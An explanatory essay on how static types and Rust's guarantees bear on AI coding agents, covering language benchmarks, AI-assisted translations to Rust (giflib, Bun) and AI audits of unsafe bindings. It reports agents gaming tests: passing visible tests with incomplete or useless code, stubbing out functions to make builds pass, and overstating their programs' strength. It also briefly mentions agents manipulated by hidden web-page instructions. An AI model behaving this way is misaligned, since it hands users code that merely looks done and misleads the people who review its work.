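The agents could also read the tests, and many of their programs passed them all while leaving out large parts of the specification, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about correctness. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reported that Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest, cheapest and most stable.

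The cost figures are more useful, especially where Endoh compared a language with and without a type checker. (TypeScript and JavaScript are formally two languages, but they come close to being such a pair.)

| Language | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | 75 seconds |
| Python with the type checker mypy | $0.57 | 125 seconds |
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73 seconds |
| Ruby with the type checker Steep | $0.84 | 187 seconds |
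| JavaScript | $0.39 | 81 seconds |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 133 seconds |

Type checking raised the cost by 50% in Python and more than doubled it in Ruby. Endoh suggests that Ruby's increase may be larger because the model was trained on less code for Steep, the Ruby type checker, than for mypy, the Python one. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and he agrees that static typing might become an advantage in larger projects. He helps develop Ruby and warns that he may be biased.

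### Why a low error rate can mean a weak checker

Amazon Web Services has much more data, from programmers at work. Its coding tool Kiro lets agents call a diagnostics tool, which runs the same checks that underline mistakes in a programmer's editor. In Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?*, a post that @IT dates to 28 August 2026, the company analyses about 1.5 million conversations between Amazon employees and seven Claude models from the first half of the year. For Opus 4.6, it gives the share of files in which the tool found at least one error:

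| Language | Files with errors |
|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1.6% |
| Python | 4.0% |
| Go | 8.0% |
| Kotlin | 8.5% |
| TypeScript | 8.6% |
| TypeScript with React | 11.2% |
| C++ | 12.2% |
| Rust | 15.1% |
| Java | 26.7% |

At first sight, the model seems to write far better JavaScript than Java. But the tool can only report errors that the language's checker looks for. Roughly:

*share of files with reported errors = share with mistakes × share of those that the checker can detect*

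As an invented example, suppose that 30% of both JavaScript and TypeScript files contain a mistake. If TypeScript's checker detects 29% of the faulty files and JavaScript's only 5%, the reported rates are 8.7% and 1.5%, almost the same as in the table. Kiro calls the JavaScript figure misleading for this reason and says the same applies, less strongly, to Python. An error report also alerts the agent to its mistake, so a Java file with a reported error may be in a better position than a JavaScript file without one.

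The table covers only files that the agent chose to check while it was still working on the code. Opus 4.6 called the tool in 22% of its conversations and Sonnet 4.5 in fewer than 3%. Unresolved imports, where a file refers to a library or module that the checker cannot find, were the most common error for every model. Some may only mean that nobody had installed the library yet. Users and tasks also differ between languages, so the table would not be a fair ranking of languages even if the checker were perfect.

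These low call rates weaken the argument about compiler feedback. A Rust agent has to compile its code before running it, but a TypeScript agent can often skip the type checker. Kiro mentions experiments in which agents could not finish until they had resolved the reported errors. This requirement cut the share of incorrect code accepted from about 90% to about 8%, a much larger effect than offering the checker as an option.

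### Benchmarks with whole projects

Two benchmarks from 2025, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual, test agents on issues from existing projects in several languages, including Rust. Supporters of Rust cite a SWE-bench Multilingual result in which an agent resolved 58.14% of the Rust issues, the highest share among nine languages.

That percentage is 25 of 43 issues, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The issues also come from different projects in each language. If the Rust projects happened to have shorter bug reports or better tests, Rust would come out ahead even if the language made no difference. Results can also differ greatly between two sets of issues in the same language. On the 500 Rust issues that Xiang and colleagues collected, the best existing agent resolved only 21.2%.

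Building the same program from scratch in every language avoids this problem. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write chess programs in 17 languages. Chess is convenient because the same tests work for every language. The number of possible sequences of, for example, five moves from a given position is known exactly, so a program that counts them correctly almost certainly follows the rules. Games against other programs measure how well it plays.

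The agents produced at least one working chess program in every language, even COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands. Only programs in mainstream compiled languages reached the top band of chess ratings, 1900 to 2100. Lean has a much stricter type system than any of these languages, but its program did not reach that band. Playing strength depends on speed as well as correctness, because a faster program can look further ahead, so this result is weak evidence about types. A first version typically cost $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in the more exotic ones.

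Acher and Jézéquel list six reasons why their results don't support a causal ranking of languages, including how proficient the model is in each language and how much sessions with the same task can differ. They also found that the agents' own tests were unreliable. The agents overestimated their programs' strength by 200 to 1,100 rating points, and a few programs called an existing chess library instead of playing by themselves.

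### Ronacher on what agents need

Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Python web framework Flask, thinks the debate about types and training data overlooks other parts of a language. In *A Language For Agents*, he says that agents are obviously much better in languages they saw in training, but that in his experience the quality of the tools and how often the language changes also matter. Models know Swift well, yet agents struggle to build Mac and iPhone apps because the build tools are awkward. Zig is rarer and changes quickly, but an agent with the right documentation can still use it passably.

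He thinks working out what code means is a bigger problem for agents than the mistakes a type checker detects. An agent usually reads a few files of a large project and searches for the rest. Go code normally puts the package name in front of anything it uses from another package, as in `context.Context`, so an agent can find the definition with a simple text search. In other languages, a file can re-export or rename functions from elsewhere, and agents then import things from the wrong place.

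Ronacher has a mixed view of modern type systems. Many of them infer types so that programmers have less to write, but an agent then has to run extra tools to find out a value's type, and it often doesn't. Since code now takes little effort to write, he prefers longer code with explicit types. He suggests that functions should also declare what they use besides their arguments, such as the current time or random numbers. The declaration would show an agent writing a test that it has to supply a fixed time.

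Ronacher also wants a single command that either accepts or rejects the code. If a TypeScript program runs even though the type checker rejects it, the agent gets contradictory information about whether it has finished. Rust's compiler does better on this point, but he thinks agents struggle with macros, which generate code during compilation and are common in Rust programs.

All this comes from one programmer's experience, but he proposes testing it by counting the edits and attempts agents need for common tasks. One could then change a single feature, for example by adding explicit types to a project without them, and see whether the counts fall.

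### What a decisive comparison would measure

To isolate the effect of types, researchers could keep the language the same and switch the type checker on or off, as Endoh did with mypy. Both groups would then have the same libraries and nearly the same syntax, and the model would know the language equally well, apart from its type declarations. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers could train a small model on different amounts of code in the same language.

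An experiment to answer this question would need hidden tests. In Luu's Pandoc experiment, several agents passed every visible test with code that was useless for anything else. When he told them he would also use hidden tests, they did worse on the visible tests but better on the hidden ones. An experiment that uses only visible tests, as Wu and colleagues' did, would count the useless programs as successes.

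A study of this question would need many tasks. Suppose a type checker raises the share of passed tests by 3 percentage points on average, but its effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two tasks, the average has a standard error of about 11 points, so the result could easily have the wrong sign. About 100 tasks would bring the standard error down to 1.5 points, half the size of the effect. Running the same two tasks more often doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

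A program can pass all its tests and still be easy to attack, so security has to be measured separately. When Luu had an agent briefly check the Pandoc programs for memory errors, it found some in every C program and in all but one of the C++ programs. For example, a damaged table in the input could make one of them read past the end of its memory. Luu's scores had not reflected these errors. He estimates that finding and fixing them would have made the C and C++ versions cost far more than the Rust version. Static types don't guarantee security, even in a memory-safe language. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) rates Java, which has both static types and memory safety, as the worst of the languages it tested.

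Supporters of static types most expect them to help with maintenance, but this benefit is also the least studied. Exhaustive `match` checks, for example, do little for an agent that has just written the whole program, but they help more when an agent changes it later. Researchers could measure this by having new agents make, say, 50 successive changes to the same program, without access to earlier conversations, and counting how many old features stop working. Endoh's benchmark had one round of changes, which took the agents about a minute.

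The total cost also includes people's time. Type checking added 19 cents to the average Python run in Endoh's benchmark. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, saving seven seconds of review covers that. But type checking also made each run 51 seconds longer, which costs another $1.41 if the engineer waits for it to finish. Endoh thinks such delays matter a great deal because they interrupt a programmer's concentration. Luu doesn't mind them because he works on something else in the meantime.

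## Does translating existing code into Rust with AI deliver the safety?

AI translation delivers Rust's memory safety for the parts of a program that end up as safe Rust, but code inside unsafe blocks can keep old memory errors or gain new ones. In 2026, Google replaced a C library for GIF images with an AI translation into Rust, and one engineer used AI to move Bun, a JavaScript tool with 535,496 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days. Both projects depended on extensive testing because the compiler cannot check whether a translated program still behaves like the original.

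### What C leaves out

Here is the declaration of a C function that finds the first word in a line of text:

```c
char *first_word(char *line);
```

The function takes the address of one text and returns the address of another. The returned address may point into `line`, or it may point to a new copy that the caller has to free. A C programmer finds out which from a comment or from the function's body. In Rust, the two cases have different declarations:

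```rust
fn first_word(line: &str) -> &str     // refers to part of the line
fn first_word(line: &str) -> String   // a new text that the caller owns
```

A translation with the wrong declaration may still compile. Suppose a C caller capitalises the first word of a line by writing to the address the function returns. If the translated function returns a `String`, the caller capitalises a copy and the line doesn't change. Both Rust versions also require text to be in UTF-8, so a file name in an older encoding would work in the C program but cause an error in the translation.

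An address in C doesn't include the length of the data either. This function returns the third number in a list:

```c
int third(int *list) { return list[2]; }
```

C2Rust, a tool from the company Immunant, translates it roughly like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn third(list: *mut i32) -> i32 {
    return *list.offset(2);
}
```

The type `*mut i32` is a raw pointer, an address that the borrow checker doesn't track. If the list has only two numbers, the C function reads whatever comes after them in memory, and so does this one. A Rust programmer would write:

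```rust
fn third(list: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    list[2]
}
```

The type `&[i32]` is a reference that includes the length, so this version panics if the list is too short. But every caller now has to supply the length, and the translator must work it out at each call.

C2Rust avoids such decisions by rewriting programs according to syntactic rules, as kirancodes.me's *log sins of c* explains. This preserves a program's behaviour, including its memory errors, and most of the result is unsafe code. Programmers can use it as a starting point and improve it one function at a time. The post calls C-to-Rust translation a "fundamentally ill-formed" problem.

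A language model can look for the missing facts in comments, callers and tests, and write the code as a Rust programmer would. It can also guess wrong. In the repair experiments, about a third of Claude Opus 4.8's C translations that compiled failed their tests. A model that runs into a borrowing error may also move the code into an unsafe block.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds this kind of translation through its TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a method that translates one function or data structure at a time. The model gets the full code of translated functions one call away, but only the declarations of more distant ones. Intel found that leaving out the rest of the distant functions' code did not make the translations worse, probably because a Rust declaration contains everything a caller needs for memory safety.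 The model also gets examples of how the C program uses the function, which help it infer what a data structure is for.

### Google's GIF library

Many programs use the giflib library to decode and write GIF images. Image decoders are a common target for attackers because they read untrusted files. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the giflib project as a way to remove memory-safety vulnerabilities from the C and C++ libraries that other software depends on.

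The library has only about 3,000 lines of C, according to a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026). Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, asked the company's Gemini model to translate it into Rust. They kept the names of the functions that other programs call, so that existing C programs could use the new version. Gemini sped up the work considerably, but the engineers had to correct how its code handled ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C exchange data.

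They then compared the two versions by differential testing, which means running both on the same input and checking that the outputs match. The inputs included more than 30 million real GIF files, and the two versions' renderings of each file had to match bit for bit. If all the renderings matched in the end, the rate of differences among similar images is very probably below one in 10 million. At that rate, a service that decodes a billion images a day could still get 100 differences daily.

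Real images also rarely contain the strange values that an attacker would choose, so Google added differential fuzzing, which feeds the same fuzzer-generated inputs to both versions. In six days and 200 million runs, this uncovered two mistakes in the original C code. One was in how the library decompresses image data in a rare case. The other was a write past the end of a buffer, which an earlier patch had introduced. Comparing the versions can expose this kind of bug because C continues after the invalid write, while safe Rust panics.

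By the time outside researchers reported the invalid write as CVE-2026-26740, Google's production systems already used the Rust version. Moroney (2026) entered it in the Fedora Linux bug tracker on 18 March as a high-severity buffer overflow (*Bug 2448830*). Fedora closed the entry on 30 May with a repaired version of the C library. The bug also shows that a decades-old library can still contain new mistakes, because people keep changing it.

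InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version is about as fast as the C version and that AI translations still need human oversight.

Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which shortened the longest delays. I think this is the most debatable part of the project, because the new library still exchanges raw pointers with C programs. That requires some unsafe code, where a mistake could still corrupt memory. In Android's AVIF decoder, such a mistake was harmless only because of a second defence.

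The startup Asari AI claims to need even less human help. IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom*, a promotional article, reports that the company's agents translated four C libraries into safe Rust, including one used on spacecraft. The agents translate the tests before the program and accept the result only if every value matches the original's. They ask people about only a handful of design choices per library.

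### A webcam parser with a proof

Differential fuzzing cannot find a mistake that both versions share. Runtime Verification, a company that proves properties of software, found such a mistake in Linux. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the parser that reads the technical description a webcam sends to the computer. The company used language models at every step.

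This parser has had two serious memory bugs, 16 years apart. It goes through the description twice, first to count entries and reserve memory, then to write the entries into that memory. In the more recent bug, CVE-2024-53104, the second pass could write more entries than the first had counted. Attackers used this bug as part of a method for unlocking phones.

The researchers copied the C parser out of Linux and wrote a version in safe Rust. A fuzzer then found an input for which the two gave different results. The cause was a buffer size, which the parser calculates as

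*bits per pixel × width × height / 8*

With 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product before the division is 4,294,967,296, or 2³², which is too large for a 32-bit number. In C, the result of such an overflow is normally undefined, but Linux uses a compiler setting that makes the number wrap around, in this case to 0. The researchers had compiled their copy of the C code without this setting. Once they added it, the C and Rust versions gave the same number. After one correction to the Rust code, they found no differences in 54,019 runs.

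But the number, zero, was wrong in both. The parser should have calculated about 537 million bytes for this image. Klaus traced what Linux does with the number and found no way to corrupt memory, but a size of zero can stop the camera from working, and some Linux configurations may crash. Someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier, and Klaus then contributed further repairs.

The researchers put the counting mistake back into both versions to test whether their method would detect the old vulnerability. On the same input, the C version wrote past the end of its memory and the Rust version panicked.

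They also translated the Rust parser into Lean, the proof language from earlier, to prove two properties for every possible input:

- The parser never causes undefined behaviour. The researchers have proved this, though much of it already follows from the parser being in safe Rust.
- The parser doesn't panic on a valid description. This property is harder, and by August 2026 the proof was incomplete. The researchers had proved the central part, that the first pass never counts too few entries, but four smaller statements remained.

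The harder property matters because a panic inside an operating system can stop the whole computer. AI systems wrote parts of the proofs, and Lean checked them. One of these systems found a counterexample to a statement that had seemed obvious to the researchers. A running total had no upper limit, so it could overflow.

### Half a million lines of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, as in C. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) lists use-after-free bugs, double frees and memory leaks that kept appearing even though the team fuzzed Bun around the clock. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite, so he is an interested party.

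Sumner chose a literal translation, in which the Rust code looks much like the Zig code. His team could then compare the two side by side and clean up the Rust later. The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. The result was a guide of about 600 lines, according to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One of its rules forbids using raw pointers merely to silence the borrow checker.
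2. Agents examined every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for it. This supplied the ownership information that the Zig code did not record.
3. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
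5. They repaired failing tests until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

Sumner often had to correct the process. At first, the agents disrupted each other's work with Git commands. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, and they began writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

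The reviewing agents also caught memory errors that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code asked a C library to close a connection to another process. The library closes it a moment later, but Rust freed the connection's memory at the end of the current block. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The borrow checker could not detect this because it has no information about how long a C library keeps an address. So Rust's automatic clean-up, which prevents such bugs within safe code, can cause them at the boundary with C.

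Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the team could use them unchanged. On Linux the tests made about 1.39 million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Using the model cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work.

By July 2026, the Rust version of Bun had fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version. For example, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609 in a program that ran the same build 2,000 times. Bun also became 2% to 5% faster. Not all of these improvements came from Rust, because the team improved its leak detection at the same time, and the 128 bugs include wrong colours in help text. Zig also offers array bounds checks, but the Zig version of Bun ran without them on Linux and macOS.

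The translation also introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified example:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);
```

This line adds a file to a list and checks the resulting position. In Zig, the program always adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the whole expression from release builds, so those builds don't add the file. The line worked in test builds and broke no rule that the compiler checks.

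In another case, an agent had left in a temporary value that lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered an old bug from the Zig code, which tried to write just past the end of a list. Rust panicked instead of writing there, so users' programs still crashed, but their memory wasn't corrupted.

Sumner counts about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` in the Rust code, covering about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, or 3.5%. Of these blocks, 78% are a single line, such as a call to a C library, and nearly 3,000 are longer. One reviewer spending five minutes on each use would need 27 working weeks.

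Android's Rust code has about the same share of unsafe code as Bun's and a very good record, but its programmers designed it for Rust. Bun's unsafe code comes from a literal translation that agents wrote in 11 days, so Android's record may not carry over to Bun.

Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites more of the code in the usual Rust style. It will not fall to zero, because Bun will still use C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. The team now tests a growing part of the code with Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour while Rust code runs, and has completed 11 rounds of security review with AI. Fuzzers have also run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Even before the clean-up, reviewers can search for `unsafe` to find the places that need the most attention. Zig had no such keyword, so any line could contain a memory error.

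Gergely thinks others can repeat the project if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and enough money for the model. Many old C libraries have neither the engineer nor the tests. The Ladybird browser's developers also began with a literal translation of about 25,000 lines from their JavaScript engine. According to Root.cz's *Prohlížeč Ladybird plánuje přejít z C++ na Rust, práce urychlují AI systémy*, they describe the result as C++ in the style of Rust, which works but needs improvement.

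### The timetable

In June 2025, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance urging software makers to adopt memory-safe languages gradually. Because most vulnerabilities are in recent code, gradual adoption made sense when rewriting existing code was expensive.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes in *Emerging Technology* that AI makes translation cheaper but also helps attackers find old bugs. It proposes a "Great Refactor" that would rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust, concentrating on widely used ones with few maintainers and a history of severe vulnerabilities. At Bun's price per line, the model fees for 100 million lines would be about $31 million. The total cost would be higher because many of these libraries would first need tests.

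Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, asks how long the whole industry will need in his slides for the talk *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026). His first answer is "2060?", which he changes to "2035?" if AI speeds up software work by a factor of 10 to 100. He gives no calculation for either date.

The remaining time would shrink from 34 years to nine, much less than a tenfold reduction. If all the work became ten times as fast, it would be finished around 2029. A 2035 finish would be consistent with about four fifths of the work speeding up that much and the rest, such as review and approval, taking as long as before.

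Rebert expects help from the ageing of old code and from checks that keep C++ programs within the bounds of their arrays. The overhead of these checks is now acceptable, but they do not prevent use-after-free bugs. Fil-C, a compiler that makes C memory-safe with run-time checks, does prevent them, but he quotes estimates that programs compiled with it use up to four times as much processor time and three to six times as much memory.

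He also describes a world in which AI progress levels off and rewriting all open-source code remains infeasible. Companies could then protect their own code but would still depend on C and C++ libraries written by others. For those libraries, he recommends CHERI, a processor design that enforces memory bounds in hardware.

Even after a great rewrite, some code would lack Rust's guarantee. JavaScript engines produce machine code while they run, and the Rust compiler never checks that code. Operating systems have to control hardware directly, which no language can make entirely safe. Rebert also expects parts of operating systems and many libraries to remain in C and C++.

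### What the unsafe share means

"Translated to Rust" can describe anything from raw pointers throughout to a program with no unsafe code at all:

| Unsafe share | Example | What the translation establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Direct output of C2Rust | The program compiles as Rust but can still have nearly all its old memory errors |
| About 4% | Bun | Safe code cannot cause memory errors by itself, but a mistake in one of 13,000 unsafe places can corrupt memory anywhere |
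| Only where other languages call it | A safe library with a C interface | Reviewers can concentrate on a small boundary, but C callers can still pass invalid addresses |
| None | The core of the webcam parser | No undefined behaviour on any input, if the compiler and the libraries are correct |

None of these establishes that the program gives the right results, and even the last can panic.

The number of unsafe places is often more informative than their share of the code. If one in a thousand contains a mistake, Bun would have about 13 mistakes, while a small library with 20 unsafe places would probably have none. A translator can also reduce the share without making the program safer, by hiding a raw pointer inside a function that safe code can call with any address.

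## How can code pass the checker and still lack the guarantee?

A program can compile without errors and still corrupt memory or treat a value as the wrong type. A library may contain unsafe code that violates the guarantees its types are supposed to provide. The checker may have bugs or deliberately permissive rules. Or the author may have switched off a check, which often takes a single word. This last cause matters most with coding agents, because an agent trying to get a build to pass can often edit the settings that control the checks.

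### A safe function that returns freed memory

Rust programs call C libraries through a foreign function interface (FFI), which lets code in one language call functions in another. The Rust compiler cannot check the C code, so these calls normally need an unsafe block. Programmers usually put these blocks in a wrapper library that offers safe functions to other Rust code. Whoever writes the wrapper must find out the C library's rules about ownership, lifetimes and threads and express them in Rust's types.

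Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, show how this can go wrong in ssh2, a wrapper for a C library that programs use to log in to remote computers. Here is the core of their example:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
...
let first = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
let second = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
println!("{first}");   // reads freed memory
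```

The first line makes the compiler reject any unsafe block in this program. `auth_methods` asks the server which ways of logging in it offers a user. The program compiles, but it has a use-after-free:

1. The C library writes the answer, for example "publickey,password", into a buffer. The wrapper returns a reference to that text.
2. On the second call, the C library frees the old buffer.
3. The last line reads the old buffer through `first`.

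The borrow checker relies on the function's declaration, which looks roughly like this:

```rust
fn auth_methods(&self, username: &str) -> Result<&str, Error>
```

This declaration states that the text stays valid as long as the session does, but the text is actually valid only until the next call. Because the function takes only a shared reference to the session, the compiler allows a program to call it again while still using the text from the first call. If the declaration had `&mut self` instead, the borrow checker would reject the second call, but also every other use of the session until the program had finished with the text. Returning a copy of the text as a `String` would be more practical.

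The program's author broke none of Rust's rules. A safe function has to be safe for every argument, in every order of calls and on every thread that the compiler allows. RustBelt requires a separate proof of this for each library that contains unsafe code, and ssh2 has no such proof.

### 225 bugs in 16 libraries

Momeu and Sen built an AI auditor, Crustify, that reads a wrapper together with the C or C++ code beneath it. When it finds a possible bug, it writes a program to trigger the bug. They used it on 16 popular crates (Rust libraries or programs), including the wrappers for the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Each crate had between 8.9 million and 1.5 billion downloads. The audits found 225 cases of undefined behaviour, and 202 of the programs that trigger them contain no unsafe code.

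| Broken rule | Bugs | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper must check values that cross the boundary | 66 | The wrapper accepts a length that is larger than the buffer |
| A reference must not outlast its memory | 60 | The C library frees a buffer on the next call, as in ssh2 |
| Threads may share only what the library allows | 23 | The wrapper marks a type as `Send` although its C object is not safe to use from another thread |
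| Nothing may change data behind a shared reference | 21 | The C library writes to data that Rust treats as unchanging |
| A callback must not run after its data is gone | 14 | The C library calls a Rust function whose data the program has already freed |
| Other rules | 41 | The two languages disagree about the size of a type |

The median audit cost less than $50 at public model prices. Momeu and Sen have reported 83 of their findings, including some documentation errors and differences from the C libraries. Maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 and rejected none.

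These numbers measure something different from Android's single near-miss in 5 million lines of Rust. Google counted potential vulnerabilities in Android's code, while Momeu and Sen counted every way some program could go wrong. Most of the bugs they found require a program that uses the library in an unusual way, and the 21 violations of the rule on shared references don't corrupt memory at all with current compilers. An unsound function becomes a vulnerability only when a real program calls it in the dangerous way and an attacker can exploit the result.

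A coding agent might write such calls more often than people do, though the audits did not test this. Someone who has read the C library's documentation will probably copy the list of login methods before asking for another list. An agent that takes successful compilation to mean the call is allowed has no reason to make that copy.

They do show that agents are useful for finding the bugs. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash audited one crate, git2, 24 times in total. Another model judged only one of their 838 findings false. No person graded the findings, and the judge model came from the same company as Opus. But when agents reran the stored programs from a random sample, 31 of 33 gave the recorded result.

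Openwall (2026) reports interim results from another AI-assisted audit of Rust projects, with 63 findings confirmed by running code. Its author discards or downgrades findings without a working demonstration, describing them as the main source of noise in AI-assisted security work. In the git2 experiment, by contrast, even the findings that the agents had only argued from the code were nearly all real. Many of these repeated bugs already on the project's public list, which may explain part of the difference.

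A clean audit is weak evidence that a wrapper is sound. The 24 audits of git2 found 51 defects that were not yet public, including 15 that were each found in only one audit.

### Bugs in the standard library

Rust's standard library has unsafe code inside too, and Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched it with an AI-powered scanner. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports several memory-safety bugs, some of which a program can trigger with safe code alone. He traces them to three kinds of misplaced trust, which these generic examples illustrate:

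- **Trusting code not to panic.** A library function takes a text out of a list, passes it to a function that the caller supplied, and writes the result back. Until then, the list still contains the text's old address. If the caller's function panics, Rust's automatic clean-up may free the same text twice.
- **Trusting the caller's code to be correct.** The caller supplies an object that announces three elements and then delivers five. If the library reserves room for three and does not check again, it writes past the end.
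- **Trusting the underlying system.** An operating system function returns a byte count larger than the buffer, and the library uses it unchecked.

Researchers have known about the first two patterns for years. Bae helped develop Rudra, an earlier tool that searched 43,000 Rust packages for bugs of this kind and, according to Georgia Tech, found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. The remaining bugs in the standard library are hard to find, partly because it has about 34,000 functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project that aims to replace the search for bugs with proofs.

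Despite these bugs, safe code has a good record. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (Paaßen and Davi, 2026) counts over 900 entries in RustSec, the public database of security problems in Rust libraries. At least 230 concern memory-safety bugs in unsafe code. The paper also cites two studies in which every vulnerability required unsafe code to run. So a program without unsafe blocks of its own is exposed mainly through its libraries.

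### The Linux kernel's first CVE for Rust code

In December 2025, the Linux developers assigned CVE-2025-68260, the first CVE number for a bug in the kernel's Rust code. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with each other. Binder keeps some of its records in a linked list, where each entry contains the addresses of its neighbours. Removing an entry changes the addresses stored in its neighbours, so two threads must not do it at the same time.

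The function that removes an entry from a list is unsafe. Its caller has to make sure that the entry is either in that list or in no list. A comment above the call explained why this was always true, but the explanation didn't cover one case. Another function took the lock, moved all entries to a temporary list, released the lock and went through the temporary list. In the meantime, a second thread could take the lock and remove an entry that was now in the temporary list. Both threads then changed the same addresses, which could crash the kernel.

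The compiler did everything it should here. It required an unsafe block, and the programmer supplied one with a comment that gave a plausible but wrong justification. A reviewer could have found the mistake only by comparing the comment with a different function.

Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman described an older case at a Rust conference, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. One of the first Rust components in the kernel, which displays a QR code after a crash, received a buffer and its size but never checked the size, so it could write to memory outside the buffer. He is still enthusiastic about Rust and estimates that it would prevent 60% of the kernel's bugs.

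More bugs of this kind probably remain. Momeu and Sen ran their auditor on the safe functions that the kernel offers to Rust drivers and found 11 cases of undefined behaviour in under two hours. They have not shown that an ordinary program could reach any of these cases.

### When the compiler accepts too much

Even a program that uses no libraries depends on the compiler, and compilers have bugs. In October 2026, the GitHub user jsnell reported a hole in Rust's type system under the title *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. A short version, slightly adapted, looks like this:

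```rust
struct Keeper<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {}
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::new();
    let mut keeper = Keeper(None);
    keeper.0 = Some(&text);   // should not compile
}
```

The `'static` mark means a `Keeper` may contain only values that hold no references to anything temporary. The last line puts a reference to `text` in a `Keeper`, but the program frees `text` at the end of `main`. The compiler should reject this line but accepts it.

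The program above does no harm because its `drop` function, which runs when Rust releases the `Keeper`, is empty. But a `drop` function can rely on the `'static` promise. In jsnell's program, `drop` copies the reference to a global list. When the program later reads the list, it gets different text in place of the original.

Owen (2026) reports in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that other users found variants that work in versions of Rust from 2015. The Rust project gave the bug high priority but not the highest, reasoning that a bug nobody noticed for 11 years cannot be easy to hit by accident. Exploiting it requires someone to write a malicious `drop` function.

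Another such hole was first reported in 2015. Since 2024, a half-joking library called cve-rs has used it to produce buffer overflows and use-after-frees in safe Rust. These holes hardly matter for programmers who make honest mistakes. They are more serious for a service that runs strangers' Rust code and treats the absence of `unsafe` as a security barrier. The same applies to code from an agent that someone has manipulated, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page.

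New holes can also appear when developers make the checker less strict. Huey (2026), in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, announced a new borrow checker for Rust's daily test builds, which accepts some correct programs that the current one rejects. One example is a function that looks up a key in a table and returns a reference to its value, or inserts a default value if the key is missing. The current borrow checker rejects the insertion because it treats the table as borrowed even in the branch where the lookup found nothing. The new one tracks each branch separately.

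Accepting more programs saves people and agents some rewriting, but every newly accepted program has to be safe. Huey reports no known remaining problems and asks users to look for unsoundness the developers haven't thought of. RustBelt can't settle whether all these programs are safe, because its proof covers a model of Rust, not the compiler.

### TypeScript is unsound by design

In TypeScript, some of the holes are intentional. This program passes the type checker even in its strict mode:

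```typescript
const prices: number[] = [10, 20];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = prices;
mixed.push("free");
for (const p of prices) console.log(p.toFixed(2));
```

The second line gives the list a second name, under which it may contain numbers or text. The third line uses that name to add the text "free". The last line treats every element of `prices` as a number, so it prints two prices and fails on "free", because text has no `toFixed` function.

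A sound checker would have to reject the second line, or at least prevent changes to the list through the second name. But JavaScript programs often pass lists of numbers to functions that accept more general lists and only read them. Microsoft chose to allow this in TypeScript, whose published design goals exclude a sound type system in favour of a balance between correctness and productivity. Java allows the same thing for arrays, but it checks each write while the program runs, so the program fails at the faulty line.

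A wrong type has milder consequences in TypeScript than in Rust. JavaScript is memory-safe regardless of TypeScript's types, so a wrong type leads to an error or a wrong result, not to corrupted memory. But a reviewer who sees `number` in a TypeScript declaration can't be certain that the value is a number. In safe Rust, the reviewer can rely on the declared type unless a library or the compiler has a bug.

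### Escape hatches that the author chooses

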